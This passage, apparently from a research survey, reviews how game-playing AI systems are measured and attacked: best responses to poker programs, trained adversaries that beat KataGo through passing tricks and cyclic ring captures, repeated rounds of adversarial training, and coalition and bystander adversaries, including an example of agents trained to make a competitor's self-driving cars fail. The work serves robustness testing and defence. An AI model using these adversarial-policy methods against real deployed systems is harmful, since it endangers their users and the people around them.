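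Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but considered only pot-sized and all-in bets. Its main problem was rounding. A full best response limited to those same bets could win only 90 mbb, but with 56 bet sizes even the short-sighted attacker won 2,403. Randomised rounding reduced this only to about 1,981. Designers with limited computing power had to choose between distinguishing more hands and considering more bet sizes.

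Local best response can also badly underestimate how exploitable a program is. When limited to the familiar bets, the attacker lost 536 mbb a hand to the same program, which a true best response would have beaten.

### Solving the rest of the hand during play

A program can avoid rounding by working out a response to the exact bet during the hand. This is hard because, in a game with hidden information, the best play in one part of the game can depend on parts the players never reach.

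Brown and Sandholm use a coin game to show that the best strategy in one part of a game can depend on the payoffs in another. The coin's owner sees how it landed and can either sell it or let the other player guess. A correct guess costs the owner $1 and a wrong one earns the owner $1. If the owner gets $0.50 for selling a coin that landed heads but pays $0.50 to get rid of one that landed tails, the guesser should say "heads" a quarter of the time. If the two prices are swapped, the guesser should say "heads" three quarters of the time, even though the payoffs for guessing are the same.

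*Nested subgame solving* deals with this by giving the opponent a choice in the calculation. For each hand the opponent might hold, they can either play on in a detailed version of the remaining game or take a payoff equal to what that hand was worth under the program's original plan. The program looks for a strategy that makes playing on no better than taking the payoff. It repeats the calculation whenever the opponent makes another unfamiliar bet. In the basic version, if the estimated payoffs are wrong by at most Δ, the new strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best one the program could reach by changing only its play in the recalculated parts of the game.

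*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) tested a program on a two-round version of hold'em small enough for exact calculation. The opponent could bet half, three quarters or all of the pot, and the program's simplified game lacked only the three-quarters bet. Nested subgame solving reduced the program's exploitability to 119 mbb, compared with 1,465 mbb under the leading rounding method.

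Solving the rest of the hand in detail also reduces the exploitability caused by grouping cards, from 346 mbb to 73 in a three-round version of hold'em. Omitting the opponent's way out is risky, however. In one two-round game, doing so raised exploitability from 41 mbb to 397, while the safe method lowered it to about 10.

Nested subgame solving was a key part of Libratus, the program that beat four top professionals in 2017. However, the technique's reductions in exploitability were all measured in small games, and the exact exploitability of Libratus in full no-limit hold'em is unknown.

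### Neural-network and language-model players

Many newer programs store their strategy in a neural network that learns by trial and error (*deep reinforcement learning*) instead of in a table. An exact calculation is still possible if the game is small enough. *NashDreamer* (2026) describes running the network at every information set, recording its outputs in a table, and computing the best response to that table.

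For years researchers mostly calculated exploitability in toy games such as Leduc poker, which has 936 information sets. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) made the calculation practical for five games with about 6 million to 27 million information sets each. One is Liar's Dice, and the others are versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each calculation takes less than two minutes.

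Across 7,000 training runs, simple general-purpose learning methods matched or beat specialised ones based on game theory, but their players could still be exploited. In hidden tic-tac-toe, where a win scores 1 and a loss −1, one of the better methods was exploitable for about 0.14 points a game by an approximate measure, compared with less than 0.001 for an exact solver. Exploitability also depended heavily on the training settings. The least exploitable players came from settings that rewarded random play at least five times as strongly as the defaults in widely used software, so a developer who kept the defaults could blame the method for a weakness that came from the settings.

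Researchers still have to rely on match results for larger games. *BluffJAX* (2026), a collection of hidden-information games, reports exploitability for Kuhn and Leduc poker but only results against a trained opponent for its other six games. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026), Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm trained a program to play full no-limit hold'em through four days of self-play. The program learns its own bet sizes, so it doesn't need to round bets. Over 900,000 hands it played about even with an improved version of Slumbot, winning 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb. This is weak evidence about its worst case, given how much the 2016 Slumbot lost to local best response.

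Kubíček and colleagues also report a local best response value of −1,623 ± 159 for their program. In Lisý and Bowling's tables, a negative value means that the attacker lost. If the sign means the same here, the result is encouraging, but it sets no useful limit on the program's exploitability, because the same attacker has previously lost to a program with a large weakness.

Another option is to train an attacker, as *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did against Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The attackers won about 0.25 units a round from Solly's later versions, which is also a lower bound on how exploitable those versions are.

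Most tests of language models at poker have measured winnings rather than exploitability. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) measured how many chips models such as GPT-4o and o4-mini won in Leduc and limit hold'em against conventional poker programs. An improved form of CFR beat all of them. These models are now old, and chip totals measure average-case performance. Calculating a language model's exploitability exactly would require its action probabilities at every information set, which is feasible for the 936 in Leduc but not for hold'em. The model would also have to play each hand without remembering earlier ones, or its strategy would not be fixed. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* avoids the problem by calculating exact best responses to game-playing algorithms discovered with language models, rather than to the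 models themselves.

### What an attacker would have to know

Calculating a best response requires complete knowledge of the program's strategy, including what it would do with hands it never shows. A person at the table sees only the program's bets and some of its cards. Johanson and colleagues doubt that an opponent without complete knowledge could win even the 135 mbb available from the least exploitable program in their table. Local best response needs similar access to the strategy, because it must look up how the program would play every possible hand.

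*StratFormer* (2026) notes that a best response can itself become highly exploitable if the attacker is wrong about how the opponent plays. In the Kuhn poker example, a player who believes that the opponent always bets with the jack will call every time. If the opponent never bets with the jack, each call loses a chip.

Opponents can still learn something from play alone. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker program to study earlier hands and adjust to the opponent's mistakes. It won more from weak opponents, including kinds absent from its training, and did no worse against equilibrium players. But it trained against a varied pool of exploitable opponents, which someone facing a single strong program does not have.

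Luck makes small weaknesses hard to confirm. After 900,000 hands, the match against Slumbot had a margin of error of about 37 mbb. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, so a lone player with 9,000 hands would face a margin of roughly 370 and could not tell an edge of 300 from luck. If a hundred players each tried the same line of play for 9,000 hands and pooled their results, the margin would again be about 37. One person could detect an edge of 3,000, like those in the 2016 programs, within a few hundred hands if they had found the right way to play.

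## Trained adversaries: how superhuman Go programs were beaten

Go has roughly 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, too many for exact calculation, and local best response doesn't help because it relies on rules of thumb about betting. A trained adversary avoids both problems. Researchers freeze the target system, so that it reacts by fixed rules like any other part of the environment, and train another program by trial and error to beat it.

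### Learning a best response

Timbers and colleagues call their method *approximate best response*. Their attacker works much like AlphaZero, with a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search that examines possible continuations before each move. In ordinary self-play, the search predicts the opponent's replies with the program's own network. The attacker's search uses the target's network instead, so the attacker can plan to exploit mistakes the target is about to make.

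Timbers and colleagues first tested the method in games where they already knew how much a best response would win. In Leduc poker, against a player who picks moves at random, the attacker won 99.6% of that amount when it kept its estimates in a table and 86% when it used a neural network. In a version of no-limit hold'em with only four actions, it won 99% of that amount against the random player but only 69% against a player who always calls. A trained attacker can therefore fall well short of a best response even against an opponent that never varies its play.

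Researchers can also underestimate a weakness by taking a failed attack as strong evidence that the target is sound. In chess, the attacker learned to beat an early version of a program, but not the versions saved after more training. Those versions were still beatable, since even the fully trained program could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above its fifth level. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker failed because it had no wins to learn from.

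The attack worked in Go, though in a slightly disappointing way. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree which remaining stones are dead, meaning they could not escape capture, and remove them before counting. Most computer Go software skips this step and counts every stone as alive.

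The attacker learned to exploit that difference. It steered a version of AlphaZero, which Timbers and colleagues had trained themselves, into nearly full boards where the program estimated that it would win, passed, and lost under the computer rules. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given the program the win. In one position, a deeper search lowered the program's estimated chance of winning from 100% to 23%. It still passed, because it plays the move it has examined most often, and it had already examined passing more than any other move.

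Wang and colleagues report that the attacker won 90% of games when the AlphaZero program did not search and 65% when it searched 800 steps per move. They estimate that with 800 steps the program's strength was between that of the world's top 300 players and slightly superhuman. These results did not show whether the method would work against a program far above human level.

### The attack on KataGo

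Wang and colleagues chose KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, as their target. Like AlphaZero, it learned by self-play and combines a neural network with search. Without search, it plays about as well as a top-100 European player. Each search step, called a "visit", adds one position to those it has examined. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo overtakes the best humans at around 128 visits per move, and at 4,096 it is far stronger than they are.

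The attackers allowed themselves to run KataGo's network on any position, but not to read or change its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The adversary's network began with random settings, which encouraged it to look for weaknesses instead of becoming a second KataGo. But this also meant that it would lose every game against a strong opponent, the same problem that had stopped the chess attacker. Wang and colleagues therefore started it against an early version of KataGo and moved to a later one each time the adversary was winning more than half its games. Once it could beat the latest version, they gradually let KataGo search more. They also used KataGo's own training method, in which the network has to predict things like who will end up owning each point on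 the board, because a program can learn from those predictions even in games it loses.

Predicting the replies of a target that searches takes a lot of computation. The adversary examines up to 600 positions before each move, so simulating even 100 steps of KataGo's search at each position would add about 60,000 steps. In most experiments, the adversary therefore modeled KataGo as playing its network's immediate suggestion without searching. This underestimates KataGo, but it worked well enough.

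### The passing trick

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, though it was trained with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo. It claimed one corner and left stones scattered over the rest of the board, which KataGo dominated. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules, KataGo's territory didn't count because of the scattered stones, while the adversary's corner counted in full. Just before the end, KataGo's network predicted a win by about 135 points on average. In 250 games, KataGo lost 247, typically by about 86 points.

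KataGo did fail at the game it was set up to play. Wang and colleagues had switched off its options for human-style play, and they report that it had trained on these computer rules more than on any other set. But a person might well pass in the same position, so the trick hardly shows that KataGo misunderstands Go. The trick also stopped working once KataGo searched 32 steps per move.

The passing trick was also easy to block. Wang and colleagues changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when all its remaining moves were inside territory it could not lose. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. The change hardly affected KataGo's ordinary strength, and the modified version won 46% of its games against the original.

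However, the fix created a new weakness. Some Go positions contain a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should leave it alone. The modified KataGo could no longer pass in these positions and sometimes had to make the losing move. Another adversary, trained from a different starting point, learned to set up these standoffs. It beat the modified KataGo but lost to the original.

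### The cyclic attack

When Wang and colleagues repeated their main attack on the modified KataGo, the adversary found a more serious weakness. It places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround the group with a ring. It then surrounds the ring and captures it all at once, which usually decides the game. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but typically doesn't do so in time. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

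The win rates depend on the version of KataGo and how much it searched:

| KataGo version | Search steps per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the passing fix | None | 100% | 1,048 |
| With the passing fix | 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| Original | None | 100% | 1,000 |
| Original | 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| Original | 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| Original | 10 million | 72% | 50 |

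The best-known figure, a win rate above 97% against a superhuman KataGo, is for the original version at 4,096 steps. The adversary had trained against the modified version, so its success against the original shows that the passing fix did not cause the ring weakness. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the 72% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. At 10 million steps, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

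Training the adversary took less than 2% as many games as training KataGo, but 14% as much computing, by Wang and colleagues' estimate. Most of that computing was used late in training, when KataGo was searching deeply before each move. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% as much computing as KataGo, already won 94% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move.

Odd play alone was not enough to beat KataGo reliably. Wang and colleagues also tried simple scripted strategies, such as playing random moves around the edge of the board or mirroring KataGo's moves. Playing as White, the edge strategy won 45% of its games against the original KataGo without search. None of the scripts worked well against the version with the passing fix, or once KataGo searched even four steps.

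### Beating KataGo and losing to beginners

The adversary is a very weak Go player. One of its creators, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. Wang and colleagues also put it on KGS, a public Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and earned a beginner's rank of about 17 kyu. It was at some disadvantage in these games because it still predicted its human opponents' replies with KataGo's network, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much.

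The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice beats the adversary. These results are non-transitive, like rock-paper-scissors, at a level of play where researchers had expected Go to be mostly transitive. Testing a program against highly rated opponents would therefore miss the most dangerous opponent that Wang and colleagues found for KataGo, because that opponent loses even to novices.

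The non-transitivity also shows that the adversary does not win by being a better Go program than KataGo, since it loses to beginners. Someone with enough computing could beat KataGo by training a better program, but that would not reveal a hidden weakness. The adversary did best with between 128 and 600 search steps per move, and more search did not help.

### Other programs and human players

The adversary trained only against KataGo, but Wang and colleagues also tested it, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat those programs, and the adversary chose its moves throughout as if its opponent would reply like KataGo.

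Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games on KGS against the strongest program available there, a KataGo bot unconnected to the team. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

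Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched 100,000 steps per move. In the KataGo game, Pelrine had placed the inner group by move 36 and surrounded the ring by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210, when it could no longer save the stones. The attack takes skill, because the player has to lure the program into forming the ring, hide the danger for long enough, and hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. But an expert can adapt the plan to the position instead of memorising a sequence of moves. Other players have since used it against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

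Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for about three years before this, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited either weakness. This shows that a serious weakness can go undiscovered despite heavy public use. But the players were not working together to beat KataGo, so it doesn't show that an organised group would have failed.

### Training KataGo on the attack

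In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. He kept the share small at first to preserve KataGo's strength in normal play. Wu later added positions from other forms of the attack that online players had discovered. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo when KataGo searched just 32 steps per move.

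Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half as much computing as its original training. It won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 steps. It still won by capturing rings, but in a slightly different way from the attack KataGo had seen and learned to handle.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed this contest for another year. Against the December 2023 version, they trained a cyclic adversary that won 65% of games at 4,096 steps and another that used a different method, the *gift attack*, and won 91% at 512 steps. In this attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo would normally take one back, but the adversary has arranged the board so that doing so would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. An adversary group that had seemed dead then survives,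 which ruins KataGo's position.

Wu defended KataGo against both attacks by adding positions from them to its training. By May 2024, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 steps had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 steps. Tseng and colleagues responded with an adversary that builds a larger, elongated ring, which won 75% of games against the May 2024 version at 4,096 steps. They started from an earlier adversary, so the extra training took less than 1% of the computing used to train KataGo.

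### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues tested whether KataGo was vulnerable because it had trained against too few attacks. They put the 2022 version through nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo.

With 256 search steps, each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on, and it could usually beat all the earlier adversaries too. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. The final version of KataGo lost about two games in three of ordinary Go to the version it started from, but it was still clearly superhuman.

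It could also be beaten. After a last round of training, the adversary won 59% of games against it at 4,096 steps. Tseng and colleagues also trained two new adversaries that had never played against the intermediate versions. One won 81% of games at 512 steps and the other 91%, and both used a form of the cyclic attack. In *Beyond the Board*, an online discussion of the study, KataGo's developer confirmed that even the stranger-looking of the two was attacking a ring.

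The nine rounds had produced many variations on the ring, which appeared in different parts of the board and surrounded groups ranging from tiny to large. These differences hardly matter to a person, because the defence is always to capture the group inside before losing the ring. KataGo did not learn this general defence. Tseng and colleagues propose a standard of *human robustness*, which a program meets if an ordinarily skilled person could not take over at any point in a game and reliably do much better. None of the programs they tested met it, since an amateur could have stopped these attacks almost every time.

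### A different kind of network

The Go programs known to be vulnerable probably all used *convolutional* neural networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. These networks might handle large rings badly. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a *vision transformer*, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. At its higher search settings, it played at about the level of a top professional, and it won two of three games against professionals.

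The original adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of games against the new program at 512 steps, even though it loses to human beginners and had never played a program of this kind. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 steps, a setting that Tseng and colleagues consider superhuman. The type of network was therefore not the main cause of the weakness, though they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. The remaining possible causes include self-play training itself.

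As the transformer trained, it became both stronger in ordinary play and more vulnerable to the original adversary. A convolutional network trained the same way for comparison did too.

### How much the defences helped

The new adversaries varied widely in cost and in how well they coped with deeper search. The table gives their win rates at three search settings, where Tseng and colleagues report them, and the computing that went into each adversary as a share of its target's:

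| Target | Adversary | 512 steps | 4,096 steps | 65,536 steps | Share of target's computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic attack | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic attack, larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New adversary, from an early version | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
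| KataGo after nine rounds | New adversary, from the original | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic attack | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The shares include the compute used to train any earlier adversary that the new one started from. The vision transformer's figure is high because that program had very little training for its strength. The extra training for its adversary used about three quarters as much compute as training the program itself. Tseng and colleagues also raised their estimate of KataGo's training compute, which lowers the original cyclic adversary's share from 14% to 10%.

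The defences did make attacks less reliable. The original adversary still won 72% of games against the undefended KataGo at 10 million search steps, whereas no adversary trained against a later version won more than 56% at 65,536. Both new adversaries trained against the nine-round version won almost no games at 4,096 steps, so someone who always ran that version with a deep search would have been fairly safe from them.

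Deeper search helps because it lets the program detect the capture in advance. Wang and colleagues took ten positions from games that KataGo had lost and found the last point at which it could still have won. With 1,600 search steps, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten. With 500,000, it found a winning move in eight. But adversaries trained against deeper searches adapted too, setting their traps further ahead, so the decisive mistake came about eight moves before the capture instead of six. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million steps per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion steps.

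An adversary that has stopped improving may still find an attack with more training. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred processor-days, then suddenly found an attack that worked against deep search. Tseng and colleagues say they cannot predict whether more training would have done the same for the two adversaries that failed at 4,096 steps. The ninth-round adversary exposed a weakness in the same version of KataGo at that depth.

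Pelrine tried several of the new attacks by hand, and the defences clearly made some of them harder. The gift attack worked when KataGo did not search ahead but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 search steps, because it depends on a delicate balance between different parts of the board. The cyclic attack on the December 2023 version took more than 20 attempts to succeed at 512 steps. The larger ring was much easier to copy, and Pelrine beat the same version with it at 4,096 steps on the third attempt. The vision transformer was the easiest to beat, even at 65,536 steps. A program's success with an attack is therefore a poor guide to how easily people can use it. A group of people would do best to look for the version that tolerates imprecise play.

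### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has kept improving since these experiments, and its training is still under way, according to the release notes for version 1.16.5. In 2026 the program gained support for transformer networks, which reportedly play much better for the same amount of computation. Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to expect that switching to transformers alone will remove the cyclic weakness.

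Also in 2026, Shin Jin-seo, one of the world's best players, reportedly beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start, apparently through ordinary strong play. Years earlier, Pelrine had beaten a KataGo bot while giving it a nine-stone head start. The versions and conditions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the contrast suggests that the right exploit can help a player much more than greater skill.

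The newest version of KataGo that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. Up to then, each new version had stopped the old attacks, but a new adversary had found another that worked. KataGo has since had time to train on many more ring positions, so the published adversaries may no longer work. Their results don't show whether a newly trained adversary would still succeed.

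## Trained adversaries in team games and games with several players

The Go experiments set one adversary against one program. In a game with more players, testers have to decide how many will be adversaries, and the choice can determine the result. In the three-player coin game, a target that picks A or B at random appears to have no weakness when one adversary plays against two copies of it, because the adversary averages 0 whatever it does. But two adversaries that train together against a single copy can learn to pick the same letter every round, which wins them a combined 1 point a round.

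Most published tests train one adversary at a time. A coalition test would train several together, reward them for their joint result and let them share signals that the target cannot see.

### One adversary against copies of the target

In the version of Liar's Poker that Solly plays, each player holds three hidden digits from 1 to 3. Players take turns making higher bids on how often a digit appears in all the hands combined. A bidder who is right collects 1 unit from each opponent, and one who is wrong pays 1 unit to each.

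For the three-player test, *Beyond Reasoning* trained a separate adversary for each seat, with frozen copies of Solly in the other two. Against a version of Solly that had barely trained, the adversaries won about 1 unit a round, half the maximum. Against later versions they won the 0.25 units mentioned earlier, with no material difference between seats. A larger adversary network did no better.

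In the two-player game, an adversary won about 0.12 units a hand from Solly. In the three-player game, an adversary won about 0.25 units a hand from two copies of Solly, or about 0.125 from each, so each copy was about as exploitable as in the two-player game. Neither figure measures how one Solly would do against two colluders, who could use their bids to tell each other which digits they hold. Solly also won an average of 0.17 units a hand in a 100-hand match against two expert humans, but the standard error was 0.15, so that could easily be luck.

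The same design extends to Diplomacy, a seven-player game of conquest. In the version without negotiation, testers can freeze six copies of a program and train an adversary in the seventh seat to play a best response to them. If the players divide a fixed number of points and the adversary rotates through the seats, an average share above one seventh reveals a weakness. A lower share is harder to interpret, because players advance largely by supporting each other's moves and a lone adversary has no reliable partner.

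### Training against varied opponents

Lowe and colleagues tried to stop agents from overfitting to their rivals by giving each agent an ensemble of two or three separate policies. The agent picked one at random for each training game, so its rivals had to learn to handle all of them.

The tests used simple simulated worlds. In one game, two teammates try to reach a target without revealing to an opponent which of two landmarks it is. An opponent with an ensemble of policies spent an average of 5.55 frames at the target when the teammates had a single policy each, and 4.44 when they had ensembles, a reduction of 20%. In a game where four predators chase one prey, ensembles raised the predators' average number of catches from 0.125 to 0.17 against prey that also had an ensemble. In a one-on-one game of keep-away, the benefit was only about 3%. Ensembles helped less against opponents with a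 single policy. In the first game, they reduced such an opponent's time at the target only from 4.25 frames to 4.10.

To speed up training, Lowe and colleagues made teammates switch policies together. This gave each team a simple form of shared randomness, so some of the benefit may have come from better coordination. That would fit the small effect in keep-away, where there were no teammates to coordinate. The experiment also didn't measure worst-case performance, since nobody froze a team and trained a new opponent to beat it.

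AlphaStar, a 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained in a league that included opponents built to find weaknesses. *Main exploiters* targeted the main agents, while *league exploiters* targeted the whole league. Exploiters also test robustness throughout training, because an exploiter that starts winning has found something the main agent cannot handle.

*FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses a smaller league of this type for the fighting game Street Fighter II. Each side had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. At one stage of training, a main exploiter usually beat every saved earlier version of the opposing main agent but lost to the current version, so by the league's measure the main agent had fixed its weaknesses.

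A fresh adversary showed otherwise. Li and colleagues took the highest-rated agents from the league and from four other training methods, froze them, and trained a new adversary against each until it stopped improving. An adversary that won 50% of its games would be no better than its target. In the table, the two figures in each cell are for agents that play on the left and right of the screen:

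| Training method | Rating (Elo) | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| League with exploiters | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| Growing population of best responses | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| Two agents learning independently | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two agents learning at different speeds | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Play against a mixture of past opponents | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |

On the left side, the league agent's rating was about 600 points above those of the three weakest methods. A player with that lead normally wins about 97% of games, yet the adversaries beat the league agent almost as often as they beat the others. The league had also used more than ten times as many training steps as the two methods in which a pair of agents learned together.

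However, these agents were not very strong. Most were rated below the game's built-in computer opponent, so the study does not show that a league would fail to protect a superhuman program. The study also covered only one-on-one fights, although some games that FightLadder supports have a team mode.

### Exploiting agents that cooperate

Agents that have learned to cooperate may be easier to exploit than agents trained in zero-sum games. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) suggests that this is because cooperative agents may have learned to help others in ways an adversary can exploit.

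Weaknesses in a cooperative agent are hard to test for, because any partner can ruin a joint task by refusing to work. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) therefore looks for partners that play sensibly but still expose a weakness. It tested an agent for Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The agent scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself and 4.6 with the adversarial partner. It had learned to expect the cooks to always move around each other clockwise, and it could not cope with a partner who didn't.

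An agent that adapts to its partner can have a different weakness. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. They trained an agent against a wide range of simple strategies until it could identify its opponent's strategy mid-game and switch to a best response. They then froze that agent and trained a second one only against it.

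The second agent learned extortion: it made cooperation the target's best response while keeping a larger share of the reward for itself. The target adapted within each game by fixed rules, so the second agent could learn to steer it. When Weis and colleagues trained two extortionate agents against each other, both became more cooperative. This suggests that extortion works best against a target that cannot learn from one game to the next.

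### Adversaries that take no side

An adversary can also harm a target without playing against it. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neutral agents that share the target's environment but take no part in its task. One of their examples is a company that wants a competitor's self-driving cars to crash.

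Researchers usually train an adversary by rewarding it for the target's losses, but a bystander may not know how the target is scored. Peng and colleagues rewarded the neutral agents for visible signs of failure, namely damage to the target and delays to its task. Since each neutral agent sees only part of the scene, a network with memory estimated the reward from what the agent had observed so far.

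The neutral agents reduced the target's win rate by 87% to 96% on four StarCraft II maps. In two driving simulations, they reduced its success rate by 80% on a highway and 40% at an intersection. The new reward was much more effective than a conventional one in some settings. On one StarCraft map, it cut the win rate by 80% on average, compared with 20% for the conventional reward. On another map, both cut it by 90%.

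A test that covers only declared opponents would miss this type of attack. In a free-for-all or on a public road, most other participants are neither allies nor opponents of the system, and some of them may be working together.

### Weaknesses within the target team

A team of AI agents can fail without any adversary if its members act on incompatible expectations. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) defines a *coordination failure* as one in which the agents' choices clash even though each takes the action it rates best.

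Their test compares the agents' forecasts of how much reward the team can still earn. Agents that share a reward should make similar forecasts. If one agent forecasts 100 from a starting position and its teammate forecasts 20, at least one of them is badly wrong. Gross and colleagues check candidate starting positions for such gaps and run full games only from those where the gap is large. Checking a position requires only one calculation per agent and no simulated game.

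In most configurations of four simulated environments, the method found more failures than random testing or an evolutionary search. It only examines the start of a game, so it misses disagreements that develop later. It also counts any unusually low score as a failure, so it cannot always distinguish poor coordination from one agent playing badly. Outsiders could not easily use it because it requires access to the agents' internal estimates.

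Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, also searches for difficult situations, here for TiZero, a trained team of football-playing agents. The method divides the pitch into 160 cells and groups situations by the cell the ball is in. For each cell, it keeps the situations in which TiZero falls furthest short of what another policy would achieve in the same situation, and alters them slightly to look for worse ones. The weaknesses it found include trouble with the offside rule.

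Both methods identify positions where a team plays badly, but neither trains an opponent, so an attacker would still have to find a way to bring those positions about.

### Adversaries trained as a coalition

Studies that train a coalition against a frozen system appear to be rare. In 2024, *SUB-PLAY* noted that research on trained adversaries had mostly dealt with two-player contests. Peng and colleagues come closest to testing a coalition. They trained the neutral agents to work together, froze all the others, and found that attacks succeeded more easily with more adversaries. But additional adversaries can also obstruct the target simply by being there, so this result does not isolate the benefit of coordination.

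Experiments by Lowe and colleagues separate the two more clearly because they compare teams of the same size. In their joint method, the part of the program that evaluates each agent's actions during training also takes the other agents' actions as input. In the separate method, each agent learns only from its own observations. In both methods, each agent acts on its own observations during play.

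In the hidden-target game, two jointly trained teammates reached the target in 94% of games, and their opponent reached it in 39%. When the teammates were trained separately, they reached it in 69% of games, and the same type of opponent reached it in 59%. In a game where three predators chase faster prey, joint training helped more against weaker prey. Jointly trained predators touched weaker prey an average of 16.1 times a game, compared with 9.4 for separately trained predators. Against stronger prey, the averages were 11.0 and 10.3.

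Another of their games shows that a private signal is of little use to partners who have not learned to use it together. A sender and a receiver share a random key and try to pass one of two possible messages without an eavesdropper reading it, so guessing would be right half the time. When the partners trained together, the receiver identified the message 97% of the time and the eavesdropper 52%. When they trained separately, the receiver identified it 65% of the time and the same type of eavesdropper 64%, so the key gave the partners almost no advantage.

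Cacciamani and colleagues trained teammates that learned to use a common random signal. *Coordination in Adversarial Sequential Team Games via Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar method, in which the teammates had to interpret the signals with the same network component because otherwise they did not learn a common meaning for them.

Against a frozen target, however, a coalition doesn't need a random signal, as the coin game showed. Some single joint plan does at least as well as any mixture of plans, and Celli and Gatti's method for finding a team's best response searches only for such a plan. The plan may still be elaborate. In *Ex ante coordination in team games*, Farina, Celli and colleagues point out that colluding poker players can agree beforehand that certain bets will reveal their cards, which lets them exchange information in full view of the other players.

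Finding a team's best joint plan is much harder than finding a lone player's best response, because teammates see different information. Celli and Gatti prove that even closely approximating a team's best response is computationally hard in general. Exact results are therefore limited to small games. For example, *Public Information Representation for Adversarial Team Games* (2022) computes strategies for two colluders in three-player versions of Kuhn and Leduc poker. Trained coalitions can attempt larger games, but if a coalition fails, the reason may be that its members did not learn to work together.

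None of these studies measures how much more a coalition wins than a lone adversary against the same frozen system. The closest figures are from Celli and Gatti, who calculated how much a team gains by talking during play instead of only planning beforehand. In three-player games with about 2,000 possible outcomes, talking can multiply a team's guaranteed payoff by more than 45 in the worst case, but in randomly generated games of that size it less than doubled the payoff on average. These guarantees assume an optimal opponent, so a coalition could win more against a program that makes mistakes.

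## Human teams against game-playing systems

In several well-documented matches, groups of people trying to beat a game-playing system had to find a weakness within hours or days, explain it to each other and exploit it by hand. The most informative matches were in the video games Capture the Flag and Dota 2, and in heads-up no-limit hold'em.

### Two testers in Capture the Flag

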